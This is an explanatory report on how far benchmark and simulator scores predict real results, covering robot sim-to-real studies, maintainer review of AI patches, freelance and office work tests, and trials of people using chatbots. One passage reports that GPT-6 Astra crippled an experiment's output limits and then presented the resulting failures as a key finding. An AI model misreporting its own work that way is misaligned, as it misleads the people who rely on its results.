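Matching only part of the simulator's visuals to the real scene could widen the gap between real and simulated success. In Li and colleagues' tests with a drawer, the average gap was 27 points with no matching, 33 points when they matched the drawer and the arm but not the background, and 14 points when they matched all three. They suspect that a scene whose parts don't fit together disrupts a policy more than a scene that is wrong throughout.

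Six policies then tried to pick up a drinks can:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92% | 71% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% |
| RT-1, barely trained | 13% | 3% |

The correlation between simulated and real-world scores is 0.976, but the simulator ranks the top three policies in reverse order. The correlation is high mostly because of the wide gap between the first four policies and the last two. The simulator's scores are off by about 13 points on average, and are nearly always too low.

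Correlation doesn't measure how far apart the real success rates of wrongly ordered policies are, so Li and colleagues proposed a measure that does. For each policy, they find all the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rates. They then average these figures over all the policies. For the can, the largest differences are 6.7, 5.4 and 6.7 points for the top three policies and zero for the rest, which gives an average of 3.1 points. Someone who chose the policy that scored highest in the simulator would have ended up 7 points below the best policy in real success rate. That's a small loss for a researcher deciding which idea to pursue, though it might matter to a warehouse using the policy. Across the three groups of tasks they used for this comparison, the average correlation was 0.924.

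The simulator also predicted a weakness that nobody had looked for. Octo-Base did much worse when the simulated arm changed colour. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's.

### Randomising the simulator

Tuning works for properties that somebody has measured. Developers can vary the others in the simulator during training, so the policy has to work in many slightly different worlds. If the real world is similar enough to some of them, the policy may work there too.

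OpenAI relied on this to train a robot hand, as Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe. The hand's policy practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube. The team first calibrated the simulator by sending the same commands to the real and simulated hands. The finger joints moved differently, so they added virtual tendons and pulleys. Then they randomised friction, gravity, delays, lighting and much else, using a method that chooses the ranges automatically:

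1. Start with a single calibrated value for each property.
2. Pick one property, such as friction, set it to the edge of its current range, and draw the others at random from theirs.
3. Test the policy there several times. If it does well enough on average, move the edge outwards, and if it does badly, move it back.
4. Keep training on worlds drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

The policy therefore starts with one easy world and gets harder ones only as it improves.

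The hand's vision network was more accurate in simulation when trained without randomisation, but much less accurate on real images. Without randomisation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images, an error too large for the network to be useful. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The team compared whole policies on an easier task: turning a block to one requested position after another. The score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50, averaged over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

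| How the team set the ranges | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, largest training run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two rows change order between simulation and the real world. Across all seven policies the team tested this way, the rank correlation between simulated and real scores works out to 0.75. But the real score ranged from 6% to 69% of the simulated one, so the simulated score was no use for predicting how high the real score would be.

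Akkaya and colleagues also retested an old policy on the robot. It had averaged 18.8 successes in a row in an earlier project but now averaged 4.0, presumably because the team had since changed the hand and the simulator. A measurement on a real robot can also go out of date when the hardware changes. On the cube itself, the best version of the system solved only about one in five of the hardest scrambles.

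### Correcting the simulator with real flights

A policy trained on randomised simulators must cope with many worlds, so it may not be the fastest in any of them. A racing drone needs that speed, so Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, instead used a small amount of real data to make their simulator more like one particular track. Their drone, Swift, first learned to fly in an ordinary simulator. It then flew the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. The team used these recordings to find where the drone's own sensors had been wrong and where it had moved differently from its simulated copy. The sensor errors varied from flight to flight, so the team modelled them as random. The movement errors mostly repeated, so the simulator reproduced them from the most similar recorded moments. Swift then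 trained further with both corrections.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. A pilot evenly matched with the champions would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the races show that Swift had reached the champions' level, but not that it was better. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

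The comparison wasn't perfectly equal. Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and it can sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't. But the pilots' cameras showed four times as many images per second as Swift's.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that the corrections depend on the track, the drone and its sensors. Swift can fail if the lighting changes the look of the track, but human pilots cope well with such changes. Human pilots can also carry on after a full-speed crash if the drone still works, but the team had not trained Swift to recover. Because Swift does not react to its opponent, it takes the same risks whether it is far ahead or behind. The result is strong evidence about racing on this track in familiar light, but fairly weak evidence about racing on a new track in unfamiliar light.

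### How well simulators predict real robots now

Simulators that predict real results well in their makers' tests have done less well in other tests. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a way to run trials on real robots with very little human help, found that SIMPLER's results sometimes matched real ones well, but not reliably. One policy did very badly at putting a simulated eggplant in a sink but usually succeeded with a real one. Different flaws in a simulator affect different policies, so a good correlation across six old policies doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a seventh.

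The most careful recent comparison is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). It tested five robot policies that follow written instructions, using three existing simulators and 1,115 trials on a real arm. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of the instructions, or the objects, and ranked the policies under each kind of change. Averaged across these changes, the rank correlation with the real arm was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The correlation varied widely between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the lighting and image quality changed.

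Five policies are very few for this purpose, since a random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods for each task, so it pools all 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling makes the correlation less noisy but changes what it measures. If some tasks are easy in both the simulator and the physical world and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods on each task badly. *H2RBench* therefore also checks the order within each task.

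Giving the policies a little practice in the simulator before the test raised REALM's figure from 0.70 to 0.875. The practice let them get used to the simulator's odd appearance, so their scores better reflected what they could do on a real arm. It wasn't meant to make them better at the tasks, and on some tasks it made them worse. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' pattern of failures became less realistic than with no practice. The researchers needed real-world results to find the best amount, so a team with a different robot can't assume that ten is right.

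Agreement can be much closer on a narrow task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated tests of picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things, there were fewer real trials, and the correlations were positive but much less certain. How closely the simulator matches the real set-up also matters a great deal. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general collection of simulated tasks and real ones, so systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. In simulations built to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

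So researchers can now often use a good simulator to distinguish a strong policy from a weak one, especially for picking up objects, but it is less reliable for choosing among policies that perform similarly. None of these correlations measures how closely simulated success rates match real ones, since a simulator that halved every success rate would still correlate perfectly with reality.

Developers can also learn the whole simulator from data, by training a neural network on video to predict what a robot's camera would see after each action. This saves them from modelling every object by hand. Swift's corrections applied the same idea to part of a simulator. But the network's predictions are less reliable for actions that were rare in its training videos, and a new policy may well take those actions. A learned simulator therefore needs the same paired tests as any other, including tests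 on policies that behave in new ways.

### From AlphaDogfight to a real aircraft

In air combat, a simulated result became famous well before anyone tried it in the air. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. A program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, flew with a joystick and never got to fire a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

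The program had important advantages. The Next Web pointed out that a machine in a simulation has perfect information, which nobody has in a real battle. It doesn't have to find its opponent by eye or with radar, and the information never arrives late. Fortune (2020) reported that the program also aimed its guns more accurately than the pilot, and accurate aim depends on knowing the target's position. The pilot couldn't feel the aircraft move, although he was also spared the physical strain of turns at up to nine times the force of gravity. The score is good evidence that the program was better at this simulated fight, but we can't infer from it who would have won with real sensors.

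Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, told Fortune, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone." Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported other officials as saying that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat.

AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, more than two years after the simulated contest. In September 2023, after 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, the aircraft took on a crewed F-16 in close-range manoeuvres. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the AI off, and the programs had to follow safety rules that don't matter in a simulator, which can be restarted after a collision. The flights showed that AI can fly a real jet in a dogfight. But DARPA did not say who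 won, so the public can't tell how much of the AI's 5–0 advantage in the simulator carried over to real flight.

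## Compare the automatic score with people's judgement of the work

The rule for winning a drone race is the same in a simulator and on a real track, but office work is usually judged by different rules in a test and in deployment. An automatic grader accepts a repair to a shop's checkout software if it passes the tests. The programmer who has to approve the repair also wants to know whether colleagues can read the code, whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover, and whether it fixes the fault the customer meant.

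Extra requirements can only turn successes into failures. If good work has to pass the tests and meet every other requirement as well, then

P(good) = P(pass) × P(good | pass).

The last term is the share of passing work that is good. It can't exceed 1, so the test score P(pass) may be too high but never too low. Small omissions in the grader can together make the score much too high. If a grader ignores four requirements, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time independently of the others, only 66% of its passing work is good.

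Real graders also reject some good work, so the full formula is:

P(good) = P(pass) × P(good | pass) + P(fail) × P(good | fail).

Running the grader on thousands of attempts gives P(pass) and P(fail) at almost no cost. The other two terms require people to judge the work, but they need to judge only a sample.

### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published measurements of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bugs and requests that OpenAI had stopped supporting a month earlier. METR hired four *maintainers*, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, three of the twelve projects in the set. They reviewed 296 *patches* (proposed changes to the code), 265 of which had passed the tests. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written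 the patches for 95 of the tasks. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, and did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

Maintainers differ in strictness, and the same maintainer may be stricter on some days than others. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. Many refusals must therefore have been over final details that programmers disagree about.

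METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% for human patches. Its published gaps imply roughly these averages:

| | Models | Human patches | Models relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 58% | 100% | 58% |
| Maintainers accept | 23% | 68% | 23 ÷ 0.68 = 34% |
| Gap | 35 points | | 24 points |

Without the adjustment, a reader would blame the models for the whole 35 points, although part of it comes from maintainers who also turn down good human work. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. (The averages in the table give a slightly lower figure, about 40%.)

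The adjustment has two weaknesses. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Dividing by the baseline also corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for poor ones that they accept. If they accepted one in ten of the poor patches, about 51% of the models' passing patches would be good, not the 58% the adjustment gives.

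The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal:

- The patch did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

A few rejections had no recorded reason. Better tests could catch many of the functional faults and breakages, but readability is much harder to test. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many more patches passed the tests but the acceptance rate barely rose, because patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

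METR's most important reservation is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Programmers normally revise a patch after getting comments, and the human patches in the study were final versions that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. It also tested only one agent set-up on part of one benchmark. The maintainers were reviewing old code without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. Newer models may do better, and METR has only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

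METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers look at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that the tests reject valid work more often than that. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of the failing patches, the 24-point gap would shrink by about 6 points but still be large.

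METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two other projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed could be accepted without changes. The staff roughly estimated that the patches that passed needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time people took to do the tasks themselves.

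### Freelance projects

For a lot of paid work, nobody could write adequate tests, because no program can reliably tell, for example, whether a client will like a logo. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent attempts a project that a client paid a professional to do, and succeeds if judges consider its result at least as good as the professional's. The judges can therefore compare the agent's work with a real example instead of an imagined ideal. An agent that completes only most of a project gets no credit.

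In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. About 46% of the failed attempts were finished but below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%. On 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a rise from 6 successes to about 99.

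All-or-nothing scores can rise suddenly. Suppose each project has 20 requirements, equally hard and independent. An agent that meets each one 83% of the time will complete only 2.4% of projects without a fault. If it improves to 96%, it will complete 44%. Clients would notice a large change, although the agent's success rate on each requirement has risen by only 13 points.

### Epoch AI's own work

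Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and counts how many of the requirements it sets for employees the work meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

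The missing items could be serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, designed a graph so crowded that it communicated little. As Hong and colleagues point out, the 65% may also consist mostly of the easier items, so it doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job.

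Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the average somewhat. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average then understates how much of the whole job models can do.

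*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. But the two score about the same on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A buyer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

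The 17-point gap is an average over only a few kinds of task. There were five in October, and with five, an 85-point difference on one of them could produce the whole gap. Another employer might find the two models equally good, or the other one better, so the result doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. It shows that two models can tie on a broad index and still differ a lot in how useful they are to one employer.

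### Tasks that consist mostly of judgement

Even in a demanding freelance project, someone else has already decided that the work is worth doing. Evaluators have begun to test whether models can make such decisions themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It also describes tests on tasks that are harder to score.

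In one of these tasks, models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5.

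The answer key for philosophical arguments is made of opinions, so a model's score means little unless we know how well people agree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured both for research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers rated the proposals, and the test is to pick which of two they preferred. Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so people were 27 points better than chance and the model was 10 points better. The test has only 92 pairs, which makes the margin of error on the model's score about 10 points too, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

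### Is judgement held back by training, or catching up?

One explanation for these results is that models get less useful practice at judgement, because a program can check a proof far more easily than a researcher can assess a research plan. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. It found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easy, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

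Developers could get around the shortage by having another model grade the work. METR argued in 2025 that if this works on messy tasks, the gap between automatic scores and human judgement is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model trained on such judgements might learn only to produce more of what models already favour.

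Lack of a training signal can't easily explain every weakness, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A computer can measure whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so these failures may have more to do with how long the tasks are, or how much an agent must know about OpenAI's systems.

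The rise on the Remote Labor Index supports the view that the gap is closing fast. Epoch's best score also rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although one step between two model releases is weak evidence of a trend. Newsroom America reports that on METR's evaluation-design task, models such as Opus 5.5 have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. This seems inconsistent with METR's staff finding none of the designs useful, unless the bar is lower than actual usefulness. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

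The freelance results are strong evidence against the idea that models improve only at work a program can score. They are weaker evidence about choosing what to do, because a freelance project starts with a client's request and ends in something the client can inspect. The two views are therefore compatible. Models seem to be catching up quickly on work that somebody else has specified, even when only people can judge the result. They still do badly at deciding which work is worth doing, and nobody has measured progress on that well enough to say how fast it is. The shop could reasonably expect an agent to produce a usable product page fairly often, but it has much less reason to trust the agent's view of whether customers want one.

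### Grade a small sample by hand

A buyer can find out how far an automatic score overstates success on its own work in a few days. The shop could do it like this:

1. Write down the question before anyone sees the work. "Would you put this change live without editing it?" is better than a mark out of ten, because the shop will act on the answer. Graders should also give a main reason for each refusal.
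2. Draw the agent's changes at random, with 60 that passed the tests and 20 that failed. Add 40 changes by human programmers that really went live.
3. Remove anything that reveals who wrote a change, and shuffle them all together.
4. Have two programmers grade every change separately. They should not grade their own work, which they would recognise.
5. Let them discuss the changes they disagreed about and settle on a verdict, but keep the original grades.

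Suppose the graders accept 36 of the 60 passing changes, 1 of the 20 failing ones, and 34 of the 40 human ones. If the agent passes the tests 80% of the time, its acceptance rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Even this small sample rules out an 80% acceptance rate for the agent. The graders accept 85% of the human changes, so the agent's rate relative to people is 49% ÷ 0.85, or about 58%. This margin of error is wider, about 14 points, because the human rate is uncertain too.

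The original grades show how far the two programmers apply the same standard. Suppose that, of the 60 passing changes, both accepted 30, both refused 18, and they disagreed about 12. They agreed on 80%. But each accepted 60%, so they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% even if they had picked at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

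A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everything fails. The best agent's initial success rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, without looking at the work, would agree about 95% of the time. METR gave scikit-learn's two maintainers different patches, so its study can't show how often they would have agreed.

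If kappa is low, the recorded reasons usually help explain the disagreement. If the programmers disagree about whether a fault is gone, they may need a better way to reproduce it. If they disagree about style, the shop needs to decide whose style counts. After rewriting the standard, the programmers should grade a new sample, because they will remember the verdicts they argued over in the old one.

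Baig and colleagues found that two steps helped them build a test with high agreement: having researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and keeping only the comparisons the researchers felt strongly confident about. The shop can copy the discussion but should keep the doubtful cases. Discarding them is reasonable for an exam that needs dependable answers, but the shop wants to know how much of the agent's ordinary work is acceptable, and that work includes doubtful changes.

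Graders' standards also drift. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. Schipper expected his standard to slip, and a script he had set up to measure this showed a drop of three quarters of a level. Shuffling the agent's changes together with the human programmers' keeps such drift from favouring either. Slipping a few of the first changes back in at the end, to be graded again, would show how large the drift is.

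The two programmers may agree closely and still be applying the wrong standard, since both may refuse untidy code that no customer would notice. The shop can put the accepted changes live and see how many last the 30 days that its claim requires. To find out whether the refusals were justified, it would have to release some of the refused changes too, preferably where another fault would do little harm.

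## Test the system together with the people who will use it

Grading finished changes by hand shows whether the agent's work is good. But people at the shop also have to describe the fault to the agent, read its reply and act on it. Many tests leave these people out by giving the model a complete, clearly written question and grading the answer. A model can therefore do very well on a test while the people who use it do no better than people who don't.

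### How three good rates make a poor one

Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant for customers. Some of them write in because the shop charged them tax twice, and the refund procedure depends on the country they ordered from. A customer gets the money back if three things happen in turn:

1. The customer mentions the country, which 80% do.
2. The assistant, knowing the country, explains the right procedure, which it does 95% of the time.
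3. The customer understands the explanation and follows it, which 70% do.

Each rate counts only the customers who got through the step before, so the rates multiply:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 53%.

A tester who wrote complete questions and graded the answers would report a score of 95%. Replacing the model with a perfect one would raise the refund rate only to 56%. Either of two other changes would raise it more without affecting the test score. If the assistant asked for the country, so that 95% of customers gave it, the rate would be 63%. If it instead wrote shorter replies that 90% of customers followed, the rate would be 68%.

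People can also succeed after a system gives them a wrong answer, if they notice the mistake. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who made 736 paired decisions. Their invitations didn't mention that the model would sometimes be wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on its false answers.

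A success rate also needs to be compared with how often people succeed without the system. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a system's usefulness as the change in what a person can achieve because they used it. If 50% of customers already got their refund by reading the shop's help page, the assistant adds only 3 points.

### The public and medical chatbots

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, the group behind the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a randomised trial of medical chatbots with 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors helped write its ten medical scenarios, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers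 assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). The control group could use any other source, such as a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Neither result was better than the control group's. If the four groups were about equal in size, chance could move each of these rates by about 5 points either way, far less than the 60-point gap between the models alone and people using them to identify conditions.

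The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems, one for each step in the refund example. Users often didn't know what to tell the models, the models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings, and users struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. The second problem comes from the models, and the third partly does, so it would be unfair to blame users for the whole gap.

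The participants were acting out a scenario. A person who is really ill knows more about the symptoms than a page of text can convey, but may also be too frightened or tired to read a long reply. The trial is therefore better evidence that the 94.9% doesn't carry over to people using the system than of the exact rate among real patients.

Doctors learn to handle the first step by asking questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a classic study in which doctors read the referral letter and questioned the patient, and their diagnosis at that point matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients. In July 2026 they tested whether three newer models also ask before they advise. One scripted patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later revealed having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose. In 9 of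 12 conversations across four such cases, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask first, none of the first replies gave such advice.

The demonstration was small, with one run per case and no real patients. It suggests that chatbot makers can fix part of the first step without a better model. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication at the start.

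### Beginners in a laboratory

Leading models have beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which worries biosecurity specialists because such models might help a beginner do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three.

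Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The trial is strong evidence against the 27% forecast, because only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%. But the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubles a beginner's chances, as the forecasters expected. So few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

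Partial progress gives some evidence that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a later step is also counted at every earlier one. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative.

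Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong and may not have got the best out of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the knowledge they lacked was easier to show than to write down.

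Beginners gained much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. The people and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that beginners can get useful answers from a model and then lose much of the benefit in the laboratory.

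### Experienced programmers

METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), instead tested experienced programmers. Its 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

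Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted a cut of 38% to 39%. Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

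A simple model shows how a capable tool can slow someone down. Let *T* be the time a task takes without AI, *c* the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, and *q* the chance that the result is usable. If the programmer starts again by hand whenever it isn't, the average time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *q*)*T*,

so AI saves time only if *q* is greater than *c*/*T*. Suppose *c* is 25 minutes and *q* is 40%. A one-hour task then takes 61 minutes on average. A newcomer who would need two hours for the same task finishes in 97 minutes, saving 23. This fits the finding that AI slowed the programmers more on tasks they knew well. A benchmark measures something like *q*, but the shop also needs to know *c* and *T*, which depend on its staff.

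Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and METR soon repeated the experiment. In February METR (2026) reported on 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who had worked on more than 800 tasks since August 2025. The ten returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

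METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helps most. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work.

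Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 one-hour tasks and 50% on another 40. The true saving across all 100 tasks is 26%. If programmers keep half of the second kind out of the trial, the measured saving will be 20%. As AI becomes more useful, there will be more tasks of the second kind, and it will be harder to find people willing to do them without AI.

The alternatives also have problems. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of its staff's work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings for seven people ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a loose upper limit, partly because people give an agent tasks they would not otherwise have done. Surveys are even easier to run, but METR (2026) noted when publishing a newer survey that people's own estimates in the first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage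 points.

### Tutors that pupils use, and tutors they ignore

The comparison is harder when the goal is learning, because a pupil who answers correctly with a tutor's help may not have learned anything. Researchers therefore test pupils afterwards without the tutor, and report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes built some lessons around Gemini's tutoring mode. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true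 gain could be negligible or very large. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests without knowing which pupils had used it.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while others had their usual extra lessons. Over a school year, the Khan Academy group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more, which is about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the pupils in that group tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen pupil, but most pupils didn't use it that way.

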